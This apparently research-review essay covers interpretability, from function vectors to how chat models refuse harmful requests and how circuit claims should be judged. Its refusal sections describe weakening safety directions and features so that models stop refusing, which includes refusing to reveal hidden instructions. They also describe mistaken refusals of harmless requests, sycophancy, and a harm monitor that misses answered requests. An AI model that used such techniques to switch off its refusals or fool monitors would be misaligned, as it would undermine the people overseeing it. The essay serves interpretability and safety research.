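Todd and colleagues then added the vector to a middle layer while the model read a word with no examples or instructions. Across six tasks, this raised GPT-J's accuracy from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent and the largest Llama 2 model's from 8.2 to 83.8 per cent. The vector for antonyms also worked in ordinary sentences. After text such as 'The word "x", means', GPT-J gave the opposite of x 55 per cent of the time with the vector and 1.5 per cent without it. This is good evidence that labels such as "antonym" and "country to capital" can match something inside a model.

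Some labelled tasks seem to combine smaller units. The team took the vector for naming the capital of the first country in a list, added the vector for copying the last item, and subtracted the vector for copying the first. With the resulting vector, GPT-J named the capital of the last country 60 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent when given ten examples of that task. The same method produced the antonym of the last word only 7 per cent of the time, so not every task divides this neatly.

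### Whether examples and instructions produce the same signal

A person can ask a model for capital cities by giving examples or by writing "Map a country to its capital city". Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extracted function vectors from both kinds of prompt for about 50 tasks. Both kinds of vector worked, but they came mostly from different attention heads. Seven of the top 20 heads were the same for both kinds of prompt in the Llama-3.2-3B models, and four were the same in the Llama-3.1-8B models. With about a thousand heads, chance would produce an overlap of only about 0.4, so the signals are partly related.

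Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding one, perhaps because they contain different information. However, adding the same vector twice did about as well in some models, so part of the benefit comes from adding a larger vector. Heads chosen for instructions could still produce a fairly good vector from examples, but heads chosen for examples generally did worse with instructions. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of prompt activate partly overlapping mechanisms, but note that their method may have missed a common signal.

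Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, looked for such a signal. They tested seven relations, including antonyms and plurals, using English questions, questions in another language and multiple-choice questions. Function vectors for the same relation were almost unrelated between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. The team then selected heads whose outputs were similar for the same relation in every format, and used them to build "concept vectors". These heads were largely separate from those used for the function vectors.

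Researchers tried to make Llama-3.1-70B give the opposite of "salty" in a prompt that also contained examples of translation into French. A function vector from English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. One from multiple-choice prompts instead raised the probability of an opening bracket, the start of a multiple-choice answer, by 53 points. Concept vectors raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 points, whichever format they came from. The label "antonym" therefore matches a signal that is fairly independent of format, though in most tests this signal had less effect on the answer than a function vector from the right format.

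A model's signal for a task may also be brief. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that effective function vectors tend to form only at certain tokens, such as the colon before an answer. A model that has recognised a task does not necessarily keep one transferable signal for it throughout the prompt.

### Why a common trigger can start different procedures

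Todd and colleagues describe a function vector as triggering a procedure rather than performing the task itself. Suppose the task is giving antonyms. If adding a fixed vector directly turned "hot" into "cold", adding it to "cold" would move further in the same direction instead of returning to "hot". So later parts of the model have to combine the vector with the particular word. Function vectors also stop working when added in late layers, presumably because too little of the model remains for that step. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) found that vectors that researchers train instead of extracting act mainly through a few later attention heads.

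Suppose the adding machine from earlier had a button marked "add". Pressing it would start the machine on both 8 + 7 and 48 + 37, but the machine would still look up the first answer and work out the second column by column. Someone who studied only the button would conclude that addition was a single computation. Similarly, one vector for "country to capital" could make a model recall famous capitals by one computation and obscure ones by another.

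Such differences are hard to see in function vectors because researchers extract each vector by averaging over many prompts for a task, which mainly preserves what the prompts have in common. An average success rate also does not show whether the failures belong to one group. A better test would be to add the same vector to different groups of prompts, find a circuit for each group, and check whether each circuit also works for the other groups.

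Different triggers can also lead to the same procedure. Llama-3.1-8B must distinguish a question about months from a plain sum to answer one with a month and the other with a number, but it uses the same neurons to add 6 and 8 in both.

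## Whether refusing a request is one computation

One function vector can trigger several procedures, whereas refusal may be one procedure with several triggers. Researchers usually study it under the label "refusing harmful requests", and how well that label matches a single computation matters for safety. If a model refuses all such requests by the same computation, testing it on questions about weapons also tells a developer something about how it handles questions about medicines, but if it uses several computations, the developer has to check each one.

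### What the label combines

Refusing a harmful request involves at least three steps: recognising the harm, deciding to refuse, and wording the refusal. Models also refuse for reasons other than harm. A chatbot may decline to phone a restaurant because it can't make calls, or to say how tall "she" is because the user hasn't said who she is. It may also refuse a harmless request by mistake, such as one about how to kill a frozen computer program.

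A model could handle these cases in three ways. One mechanism could detect every kind of request the model refuses and produce the refusal. Separate detectors for different kinds of request could feed one shared refusal stage. Or each kind of request could have its own circuit for both detection and refusal. These three structures predict different results for most tests.

| Test | One mechanism | Several detectors, one refusal stage | Separate circuits |
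|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the model's activity across kinds of refusal | Similar throughout | Different early, similar late | Different throughout |
| Disrupt an early part found on one kind | Affects all kinds | Mainly affects that kind | Mainly affects that kind |
| Disrupt a late part found on one kind | Affects all kinds | Affects all kinds | Mainly affects that kind |
| Strengthen the signal for one kind | More refusals of everything | More refusals of everything | More refusals of everything |

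The last test cannot distinguish the structures, yet much of the evidence on refusal comes from tests of that type.

### The case for one mechanism

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in activation space largely governs whether a chat model refuses harmful requests. But many components can produce the signal that this direction describes. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports that in OLMo-3-7B, a model from the research institute Ai2, the most important attention head accounted for only 12 per cent of the heads' measured contribution to the refusal decision, and it took 67 heads to reach 80 per cent.

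Circuits for refusing different kinds of harmful request also overlap. *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal* (Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) used EAP-IG to find circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for refusing requests about crime, hate, health, law and sex. Each circuit contained the top-scoring 20 per cent of channels, where a channel is one of the 4,096 numbers that an MLP block adds to the residual stream. The average Jaccard overlap between two circuits (the channels they share divided by the channels in at least one of them) was 0.57, with every pair between 0.54 and 0.61. Two random 20 per cent subsets would have an overlap of about 0.11, because they would share 4 per cent of all channels and together cover 36 per cent.

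Kasliwal and colleagues conclude that refusal depends on a largely shared subnetwork rather than five separate mechanisms. However, their method captures only part of what "refusal" covers. They ran the model twice on each harmful request, once with the opening words of a refusal added and once with the opening words of a helpful answer. EAP-IG scores differences between runs, and these two runs are identical up to the end of the request. It therefore assigns no importance to anything the model does while reading the request, including recognising harm.

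All five categories also used the same set of openings, so we would expect substantial overlap if the model has a shared way of continuing a refusal, whether it has one detector or five. The results come from a single random seed, so it is also unclear how much two circuits for the same category would overlap.

In a more informative experiment, they retrained only the channels in one category's circuit to make the model refuse more harmful requests. After they did this for crime, Llama refused 90 to 100 per cent of requests in the other four categories of a separate benchmark, up from 50 to 76 per cent. In another test, it still refused fewer than 3 per cent of harmless requests. The retraining seems to have strengthened something that all five categories use and that harmless requests mostly don't activate.

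### Recognising harm without refusing

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested whether chat models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. To distinguish the two, they used harmful requests that a model answered and harmless requests that it refused. They recorded activations at the last token of the request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the fixed markers that end the user's turn.

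At the end of the request, harmful requests that the model answered resembled other harmful requests, but at the end of the prompt they resembled the harmless requests that it answered. Harmless requests that the model refused looked harmless at the first position and like other refused requests at the second. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the first position mainly reflects harm and the second mainly the decision to refuse.

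Zhao and colleagues then found a harm direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.1. Strengthening either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals could not distinguish them. To separate their effects, the researchers described a request to the model, asked whether it could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. For a request to make a cake, the model replied "No". Strengthening the harm direction changed this to "Certainly", but strengthening the refusal direction did not.

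The second half of that result is ambiguous because "No" is also a typical word of refusal. One example helps to resolve this. When asked whether a dangerous request was harmful, the model correctly replied "Certainly", but strengthening the refusal direction changed the reply to "No". The refusal direction therefore seems to push the model towards words of refusal even when they mean that a request is safe, whereas the harm direction changes the model's judgement of whether the request is harmful.

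*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports a similar separation in a multilingual model. Harm was most detectable in the middle layers, where the harm directions for English and several Indian languages were almost parallel. The change that accompanied refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction in every layer and grew much larger in later layers.

The mistaken refusals are better evidence that a model has several detectors than the separation of harm from refusal, which could be two steps of a single mechanism. The model's activations at the end of those requests looked like those for harmless requests, so something other than this harm signal probably led to the refusal.

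### What refusal responds to in four models

In a September 2026 comparison of four models, Reblitz-Richardson examined what information the decision to refuse depends on. A model might draw on everything it represents about right and wrong, or it might respond to a narrower signal for harm.

To test this, Reblitz-Richardson found a set of directions related to moral content and swapped only the part of the activations along those directions between matched requests that should lead to opposite judgements. The table gives the share of a full swap's effect on refusal and on the model's moral judgement that this partial swap reproduced. The last column shows how swapping the harm direction alone affected refusal.

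| Model | Moral content, effect on refusal | Moral content, effect on judgement | Harm alone, effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.59 |

In OLMo, refusal responds mostly to harm, and adding more moral content to the swap hardly increases the effect. Harm alone has a larger effect than the moral directions because most of the harm direction lies outside them. In Llama, moral content affects refusal about as much as it affects judgement. Qwen falls in between, but its result is unresolved because there were only 19 pairs of requests. The evidence for the fourth model, GPT-OSS-20B, is only a correlation. Its refusal direction was more similar to the harm direction (0.49) than to the rest of the moral content (0.13).

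The OLMo result is based on 42 pairs, and the 95 per cent interval for a related comparison between judgement and refusal includes zero. OLMo also refused only about 17 per cent of the most severe requests in one test, so there was little refusal to explain. Still, the contrast with Llama is large enough to suggest that "recognising harm" is not the same step in every model, just as the IOI prompts fell into different groups in GPT-2 and Pythia.

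The refusal decision and the moral content also developed differently during the training of OLMo, for which Ai2 has released earlier versions. The moral directions at the end of pretraining had a cosine similarity of 0.76 with those in the finished model, compared with only 0.16 for the refusal direction. The later training that turned OLMo into a chat model therefore seems to have built most of the refusal signal but mainly reoriented moral distinctions that already existed.

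### Eleven kinds of refusal

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) studied refusals of several kinds of request, not only harmful ones, using 11 sets of prompts. Six sets concerned safety or policy, two contained requests for things a model cannot do, two lacked necessary information, and one contained harmless requests that models tend to refuse by mistake. For each set, they found a direction that separates its prompts from ordinary ones in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B.

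In Gemma, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were almost perpendicular. Geometry alone can produce a value of 0.5, so it doesn't show that two kinds of refusal share half a mechanism. Most of the directions start from the same set of ordinary prompts. If the average activations for those prompts and for two kinds of refusal form an equilateral triangle, the two directions meet at 60 degrees and have a cosine similarity of exactly 0.5, even if the two kinds of refusal are unrelated. The differences between pairs are more informative. Directions for safety and policy were more similar to one another than to those for inability or missing information.

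Despite these differences, strengthening any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused. Gemma refused at least 92 per cent of the test prompts, harmful and harmless alike. Refusal rates this high left little room for the directions to differ, but strengthening them less also increased refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together. The wording of the refusals varied with the direction. For example, the direction for missing information produced short expressions of confusion, while the safety directions produced warnings about harm or illegality.

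Weakening the directions had less uniform effects. When Joad and colleagues weakened the safety direction, safety refusals largely disappeared, but the models still refused about 30 to 50 per cent of the prompts involving inability or missing information. Weakening a component common to all 11 kinds reduced refusals much more broadly. It is hard to explain the first result if every refusal comes from one mechanism, or the second if the circuits are completely separate.

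The team also broke the activations down into sparse autoencoder features. A small core of features was active across many kinds of refusal, while a larger number, including some related to legal disclaimers, were active in only one or a few. This suggests that refusals share a stage of computation, with additional parts for particular reasons or styles. Joad and colleagues looked only at the token just before the reply, so they could have missed larger differences at the point where the model detects the problem.

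### Controlling refusal and producing it

Joad and colleagues compare steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations, to turning a single control knob. Successful steering does not show that the model normally refuses by a single mechanism, because adding a large amount of a direction can make a model refuse even if real requests never change its activations in that way.

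The directions also overlap, which makes their effects more alike. At a cosine of 0.5, a push of strength 10 along the missing-information direction is also a push of strength 5 along the safety direction. If that is enough to cause a refusal, both directions will appear to have the same function, even if they belong to separate circuits. Using a refusal rate makes separate circuits even harder to distinguish because it measures only whether the model refused, which is the result every refusal circuit produces.

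Finding many directions that control refusal doesn't prove that a model has several refusal mechanisms. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched Gemma, Qwen and Llama models for such directions. They found regions of activation space, with up to five dimensions, in which every direction they sampled tended to affect refusal.

Two perpendicular directions are not necessarily independent, because later layers can mix them. Wollschläger and colleagues found that changing one could alter the strength of the other in later layers. They therefore counted two directions as independent only if changing either one left the strength of the other unchanged in every layer. They found several directions that influenced refusal and came close to meeting this standard. Changing several of them together had a larger effect than changing one,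 which suggests that they capture different aspects of refusal.

Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal. But they selected directions for their power to control refusal, so they could have found control points that the model rarely uses on its own. Separate control points could also feed the same later stage. They acknowledge that they may also have missed more distinct mechanisms, because they optimised all the directions towards the same target replies.

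Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, directly examined the gap between what can control a behaviour and what normally produces it. They studied refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each behaviour, they took a direction that controls it, then looked for one circuit that produces the signal along that direction and another that carries the signal to the output.

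For refusal, the direction seems important to the model's own computation. Disrupting the first circuit and then restoring only the normal signal along this direction recovered 94 per cent of the lost tendency to refuse, measured at the end of the prompt. For sycophancy, a small circuit carried about 92 per cent of the effect of steering, but the steering direction explained less than a third of the difference between the model's behaviour under sycophantic and non-sycophantic instructions. A direction can therefore control a behaviour well but account for only a small part of how the model normally produces it.

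Even for refusal, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu do not claim that ordinary refusals use the same circuit that carries steering. Their recovery result also depends on how they disrupted the model. It covers only harmful requests, so it doesn't show whether refusing a request because the model is unable to fulfill it depends on the same direction.

Retraining has the same weakness as steering, because it can teach channels to produce refusals even if they apparently contributed little to refusal before. When Kasliwal and colleagues retrained the lowest-scoring channels instead of the circuit, Llama's refusals of sexual requests rose from 8 to 46 per cent, compared with 64 per cent when they retrained the circuit. The spread of refusal from crime to other categories is therefore weaker evidence of how the original model worked.

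### Crime and hate, medicine and law

*Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) studied the same five categories of harm but compared harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topic. This comparison therefore includes what the model does while reading the request, which Kasliwal and colleagues' comparison leaves out. Eswar, Seth and colleagues looked for neurons that push a model towards answering harmful requests in particular. Switching these neurons off made the models refuse more often.

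In Qwen3-8B, the neurons for hate and those for crime overlapped by 0.45, and the neurons for medical and legal requests overlapped by 0.29. The overlap between these two groups was at most 0.13. Llama-3.1-8B had the same groups, but they were less distinct. Such groups would be unexpected if the models used a single detector for every kind of harm.

Kasliwal and colleagues' figures show a weaker version of the same pattern. The circuits for crime and hate overlapped by 0.61, as did those for health and law, while the four pairs across these groups overlapped by 0.54 to 0.56. The grouping is therefore clearer when the comparison includes reading the request than when it covers mainly how a refusal continues. Several detectors with a shared refusal stage would produce this difference, but the evidence is only suggestive because the two studies used circuits of different sizes and measured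 different parts.

What the neurons represent is also uncertain. Eswar and colleagues scored them by two methods, and the top 1 per cent from each overlapped by only 3 to 6 per cent, yet removing either set increased refusals. They therefore describe each set as one of many that would work rather than the unique mechanism. The signal for medical and legal requests was also two to three times weaker than for hate, and the team had to remove so many neurons that the model's general abilities collapsed.

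The groups might partly reflect shared vocabulary, since requests about crime and hate probably share more words with each other than with requests for medical advice. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) found that the last token of the prompt can be used to distinguish ten categories of harm, although the same token also yields a single score for refusal. The categories were already easy to distinguish after the first layer, so much of this information probably comes directly from the words. A model could represent the category of a request without using it to decide whether to refuse.

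### Separate circuits or a shared last stage

*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, November 2026), a small study, compared these two structures, and its results favoured separate circuits. It compared how Gemma-2-9B-IT refuses harmful requests with how it refuses requests to reveal its hidden instructions. The study used 10 prompts of each kind to find the relevant features and 10 to 20 to test them, and it examined only 3 of the model's 42 layers.

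At layer 9, weakening the harm features had almost no effect, while weakening the features for hidden instructions had some. At layer 20, weakening the features for one kind of refusal mainly affected that kind. At layer 31, weakening the harm features affected both kinds. Khindkar and Povarova take these differences as evidence that two circuits produce refusals independently.

The result at layer 31 fits a shared last stage better than circuits that stay separate to the end, since disrupting a late part of one separate circuit should leave the other mostly intact. Khindkar and Povarova attribute the effect on both kinds to the model producing the language of refusal at layer 31, but that would itself be a shared stage. The differences at layers 9 and 20 are consistent with separate detectors. With so few prompts, even the main measurements are imprecise. On a five-point scale of compliance,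 the late effect of the harm features on the other kind was 0.65, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.05 to 1.35.

Another of their experiments suggests that the shared stage receives more than a signal to refuse. Gemma already refused most requests for its hidden instructions. When they strengthened the harm direction during its responses to these requests, it continued to refuse, but the rate of phrases associated with harm rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. With random directions of the same strength, the rate was about 1 to 2. Their list of phrases includes stock wording such as "I cannot provide", so part of the increase comes from a more formulaic style.

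Activating the harm features on ordinary questions made Gemma refuse 8 out of 50 and call learning Spanish "a complex and potentially dangerous endeavor". Like the changes in wording that Joad and colleagues found, this suggests that information about the reason for refusing affects the reply. The shared stage would then pass on the reason for refusing as well as the signal to refuse.

The evidence favours several detectors feeding a partly shared refusal stage. The case for a shared stage is stronger across kinds of harm than across refusals in general, because many refusals for inability or missing information survived when Joad and colleagues weakened the safety direction. Those refusals may follow separate routes that join the others late or not at all. Researchers could test this by identifying late parts of the model using one kind of refusal, disrupting them, and measuring the effect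 on every other kind, with hundreds of prompts for each. They could also swap intermediate states between kinds of refusal at several depths. If there is a shared stage, late swaps should work even where early ones fail.

*Risk and Refusal* (2026) examines how models respond when people disclose suicidal thoughts, and treats it as an open question whether the general refusal mechanism causes refusals there. It also points out that most studies of refusal measure whether a model complies, not the quality of its reply. A model that stops refusing in these conversations may still respond badly.

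## What a claim about a task's circuit can support

A researcher who writes "this is the circuit for task T" could be making any of four claims, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Average: the circuit preserves the model's average behaviour on this dataset | Faithfulness on held-back prompts, with the metric and ablation stated | A low score on new prompts from the same source |
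| Every input: it preserves the model's behaviour on each prompt | The spread of scores, and a search for the worst prompts | One prompt on which the circuit and the model clearly differ |
| Mechanism: it is how the model does T on these prompts | Interventions on the intact model with the predicted results, including on prompts the model gets wrong | An important influence on the answer from outside the circuit, or a route inside it that the intact model does not use |
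| General: it is how the model does T | The same evidence on new wordings, lengths and subjects | A version of T that the model can do and the circuit cannot |

Most circuit studies present evidence for the average claim but state their conclusions as the mechanism claim or the general one. A circuit can also satisfy the second claim and fail the third. For example, GPT-2 contains sets of edges that produce correct answers to IOI prompts through routes the intact model probably does not use.

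### What an average can hide

A circuit with an average faithfulness of 0.9 could score 0.9 on every prompt. It could also score 1.0 on 90% of prompts and 0 on the rest, perhaps because the model handles the rest with parts outside the circuit. Scores can exceed 1, so a circuit that scores 1.5 on half the prompts and 0.3 on the other half also averages 0.9.

The result also depends on whether we average before or after dividing. Suppose the model favours the right name by 4 on nine prompts and by 0.5 on the tenth, and the circuit recovers all of that preference on the nine and none on the tenth. The average of the ten percentages is 90. If we instead divide the circuit's average preference by the model's, we get 3.6 / 3.65, or 99 per cent, which barely reflects the failure on the tenth prompt.

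Miller and colleagues documented these problems in 2024 by retesting the original IOI circuit. Its scores were higher on BABA prompts than on ABBA prompts and varied widely from prompt to prompt, with a few reaching tens of thousands of per cent. When they ablated edges instead of whole components, at the word positions the circuit specifies, the median rose well above 100 per cent. This result worried them because that version of the test best matches the circuit's description. They suggest that a circuit whose scores vary this much may be partly tuned to balance very high scores against very low ones, and they advise researchers to report the worst case as well as the average.

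Some of the spread in scores comes from how the score is calculated. Wu and colleagues tested circuits of increasing size on one subject-verb agreement prompt in GPT-2 small. With 31 edges, the score was 0.27 away from a perfect 1, and with more edges it was about 80 away. Extreme scores like this usually come from dividing by a number close to zero, and here the circuit had not become 300 times worse. Without that division, the gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on prompts with extreme scores than on others. A huge score on one prompt is therefore weak evidence against the claim that the circuit matches the model on every input. An answer that differs from the model's is much stronger evidence.

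The choice of metric can also reverse a conclusion. Khindkar and Povarova removed features that help Gemma-2-9B-IT refuse to reveal its hidden instructions. The refusal rate fell from 100 to 35 per cent when they counted stock refusal phrases, but what the model disclosed hardly changed, because it mostly switched from formal refusals to evasive answers.

### Looking for the worst prompts

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso searched for prompts on which three published circuits fail. The circuits were for IOI, for comparing years, and for docstrings, a task in which the model names the next argument of a Python function. They paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 replacement prompts for the ablation, which gave a million pairs per task. For each pair they measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's probabilities and the circuit's,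 which is 0 if the two are identical and has no upper limit.

The year-comparison circuit matched the model most closely. Its average divergence was 2.09 and its worst was 5.31, and even in its ten worst cases it had the same top answer as the model. For IOI, the average was 5.15 and the worst was 14.64. Many of the worst IOI prompts involved a kiss or a necklace, so the researchers suspect that parts of GPT-2 outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. Seven of the ten worst docstring cases used the same replacement prompt, which had an argument called "file". The circuit tended to predict "file" even though the word was not in the original prompt.

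The average of 5.15 is itself poor, so the problem is not limited to the worst cases. The test was also harsher than usual, because a replacement prompt could differ from the original in its object and place as well as its names.

Sampling gives only limited support to the claim that a circuit holds for every input. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculated that 1,049 random prompts are enough to limit the divergence fairly tightly for 99 per cent of prompts, with 95 per cent confidence. Covering 99.9 per cent of prompts with 99.9 per cent confidence takes 31,236. Neither sample limits the divergence on the worst prompt. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) replaces sampling with proofs that a circuit holds for every point in a continuous region of inputs, and for a continuous range of patched values. These proofs are much stronger evidence within the region. But a reworded sentence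 may lie far outside a region drawn around the original, so they do not by themselves support the general claim.

### Formal tests of six circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the idea of a perfect circuit into three statistical tests:

- Equivalence: the circuit does better than the model on about as many prompts as it does worse.
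- Independence: after the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains has no relation to the full model's performance.
- Minimality: every edge matters more than an edge from a randomly added path.

They applied the tests to six circuits. Two came from small transformers compiled from a known program instead of trained, so the right circuit was known in advance.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
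|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Comparing years | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The induction and docstring circuits come from very small models, and the two circuits from GPT-2 failed every test. The tests are strict, though, and the GPT-2 circuits are far from arbitrary. Both were more faithful than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model's edges. But Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the year-comparison circuit's edges, and about a fifth of the IOI circuit's, with little effect on faithfulness.

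The independence test bears most directly on the mechanism claim, because it checks whether the rest of the model still contains information about the task. A circuit can pass the equivalence test without matching the model on any prompt, if it overshoots on half of them and undershoots on the other half. Passing either test means only that the researchers found no significant difference, and they did not measure how often the tests fail to detect a real one.

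### Mistakes that the circuit does not make

The main addition since then is a test that uses the model's errors. If a circuit is how the model does a task, the circuit should give the same wrong answers as the model. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* measures agreement between the circuit and the model separately on prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong.

GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 IOI prompts. Under mean ablation, the original circuit had a faithfulness of 0.956. It agreed with the model on 99.5 per cent of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2 per cent of those the model got wrong. On the rest of the errors, the circuit chose the right name. Because errors are rare, the circuit and the model agreed on about 98.8 per cent of all prompts, so an ordinary average would not reveal their disagreement on the errors.

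Circuits from automated methods reproduced between 11.4 and 41.7 per cent of the errors under the same ablation. The rarity of errors does not fully explain why circuits match them less often than right answers. On a set of science questions, Gemma 2 2B was wrong on 38 per cent of the examples used to find the circuit, yet a circuit with 1 per cent of the edges matched 80.3 per cent of the model's right answers and only 54.4 per cent of its wrong ones. Similar scores between answers explain more of the gap. Models tend to make mistakes when two answers score similarly, and a small inaccuracy in the circuit can then change the outcome. When the researchers compared right and wrong answers with similar margins, several of the gaps on science questions shrank and one in Llama disappeared, but the IOI gap remained.

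They then looked for what the IOI circuit lacked. Adding 63 outputs of attention heads at particular word positions raised its agreement on errors from 14.2 to 75.1 per cent on new prompts, while agreement on right answers fell by only 0.41 points. Random additions of the same form never raised agreement on errors above 41.3 per cent. Part of the missing influence came from the object in the sentence. The team took 137 errors that the larger circuit newly reproduced and replaced the information from the object, such as "bone", with information from "snack", which restored the right name in 107 of them. The search for worst prompts had also suggested that the object matters, because it turned up kisses and necklaces. The 2022 recipe describes how GPT-2 usually gets IOI right, but it does not mention the object, which helps determine when the model goes wrong.

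Some newer work still treats success at the task as the goal. *Certified Circuits* (2026) finds circuits with guarantees of stability. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, its circuits used about a third of the network and classified 95 per cent of images correctly, compared with 78 per cent for the full network. The circuits may be useful as classifiers, but that gap in accuracy means they must disagree with the full network on at least 17 per cent of images, so they are a poor account of what it does. Competitions also reward the average claim. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a contest that ranked methods by faithfulness across a range of circuit sizes.

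### Three ways to narrow the claim

One remedy is to find a separate circuit for each mechanism, which Rai and colleagues recommend doing by clustering prompts before looking for circuits. This adds little computation because the standard workflow already scores edges on each prompt before averaging the scores. It also keeps a mechanism that only a few prompts use from being lost in the average. But it can be hard to tell what the prompts in a cluster have in common. In a GPT-2 mixture of IOI and sequence completion, the method produced four clusters of IOI prompts and three of sequence prompts. One IOI cluster was easy to name because it consisted mostly of prompts with three people. Two others both consisted mostly of prompts with lettered people, but only one of their circuits worked best on such prompts. The sequence clusters mixed patterns of different lengths and had no obvious names.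 Rai and colleagues also leave open how to assign a new prompt to a cluster, which is necessary for knowing which circuit applies to it.

Wu and colleagues suggest redefining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. This would make the general claim that a task's prompts share a circuit true by definition. The claim would predict something only if a researcher could tell that a prompt belongs to the task without first finding its circuit. The definition also requires a standard for when two circuits are the same.

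A more radical remedy is to find a circuit for every prompt, but *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2025) shows that this is difficult. In GPT-2 small, a 1,000-edge circuit found from a single IOI prompt recovered, on average, less than half of the model's behaviour on that prompt. A circuit found from the whole dataset recovered about 65 per cent of its behaviour on the dataset, partly because averaging makes the scores less noisy.

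Their solution is to generate several paraphrases of the prompt, find a circuit from each, test all the circuits on the original prompt and keep the best. They also replaced the usual faithfulness score with one that treats overshooting as an error:

score = 1 − |m(full) − m(C)| / |m(full) − m(altered)|

Here m(altered) is the full model's result on a version of the prompt without the crucial information, and negative scores count as 0. On one marketing question, m was −0.04 for the full model, −0.16 for the altered prompt and 0.10 for the circuit. The usual formula gives more than 2, and the new one gives 0, because the circuit favours the right option and the full model does not.

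On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, circuits with 1.3 per cent of the edges of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored about 0.6. Without the paraphrases, circuits needed about half the edges to do as well. However, the method chooses each circuit by its score on the same prompt for which it reports results, which favours circuits that score well by luck. Wu and Barez looked for signs of luck in one IOI prompt. They allowed each circuit 500 edges and found that 66 edges appeared in the task circuit and in every circuit from the prompt and its paraphrases. This suggests that the circuits share a common core, but the evidence comes from only one prompt.

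A circuit for a single prompt needs no name and involves no claim about other prompts. That suits someone investigating one bad medical answer. But finding such circuits takes a lot of work, since each new prompt requires its own paraphrases, scoring and tests, and the result doesn't help predict whether the next answer will be bad.

The third remedy keeps the task circuit and states its scope. For IOI, the statement could read: "In GPT-2 small, on 15 sentence templates in both name orders, with everything else mean-ablated, these 26 heads preserve most of the average preference for the right name. They match nearly all of the model's right choices and about 15 per cent of its wrong ones." *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* recommends reporting most of what such a statement needs, including the ablation, the circuit's size and the number of right and wrong answers in the test set. This remedy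 takes the least work and is the easiest to name. However, people define the scope by visible features of a prompt, such as its template, and the model may divide the prompts differently. A researcher should therefore also test prompts just inside and just outside the stated scope.

### The case for task labels

Task labels are useful because people ask about models in human categories. For example, a hospital that wants to use a chatbot needs to know how it handles questions about drug doses. The hospital can't use the finding that "cluster 4 is reliable" until someone explains which questions are in cluster 4.

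A coarse summary can also predict well. Circuits for sequence completion transferred to every variant that Rai and colleagues tried, and a search for serious failures of the year-comparison circuit found none. A circuit can help researchers choose which weights to edit, even if it is incomplete or not the only circuit for the task. Kasliwal and colleagues edited only the weights in a crime-refusal circuit of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Refusals of crime requests rose from 42.2 to 83.6 per cent, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 1.2 to 2.6 per cent. When they made the same kind of edit without restricting it to the circuit, refusals of crime requests reached 86.0 per cent, but refusals of harmless ones reached 15.4 per cent.

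Researchers also have to choose which phenomenon to explain. When they cluster prompts, the clusters depend on their choice of metric, altered prompts and number of clusters. Even a circuit for one prompt explains a particular contrast, such as why the model predicted "Mary" rather than "John", and not why it predicted a name at all.

These are good reasons to start with a task label and report results under it. They support the average claim, and sometimes the every-input claim, but they do not show that the prompts share a mechanism. Someone would need to know that before relying on the circuit for untested prompts.

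### A refusal monitor with the wrong scope

Suppose a company wants an alarm that goes off when its chatbot answers a harmful request. It finds a circuit that faithfully reproduces the model's refusals of harmful requests, and it sets the alarm to go off when the circuit's output is strong. In a test with 1,000 harmful requests, the model refuses 950 and answers 50. The alarm goes off for all 950 refusals and misses the other 50 requests, so the company reports a detection rate of 95 per cent. But the company needed the alarm only for the 50 requests that the model answered.

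The circuit could be an entirely accurate account of how the model refuses. The company's mistake was to treat it as an account of how the model recognises harm. The results in *Decided Upstream, Written Late* suggest that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. A test set made up mostly of refusals hides this difference, much as one made up mostly of right answers hides a circuit's failure to reproduce errors.

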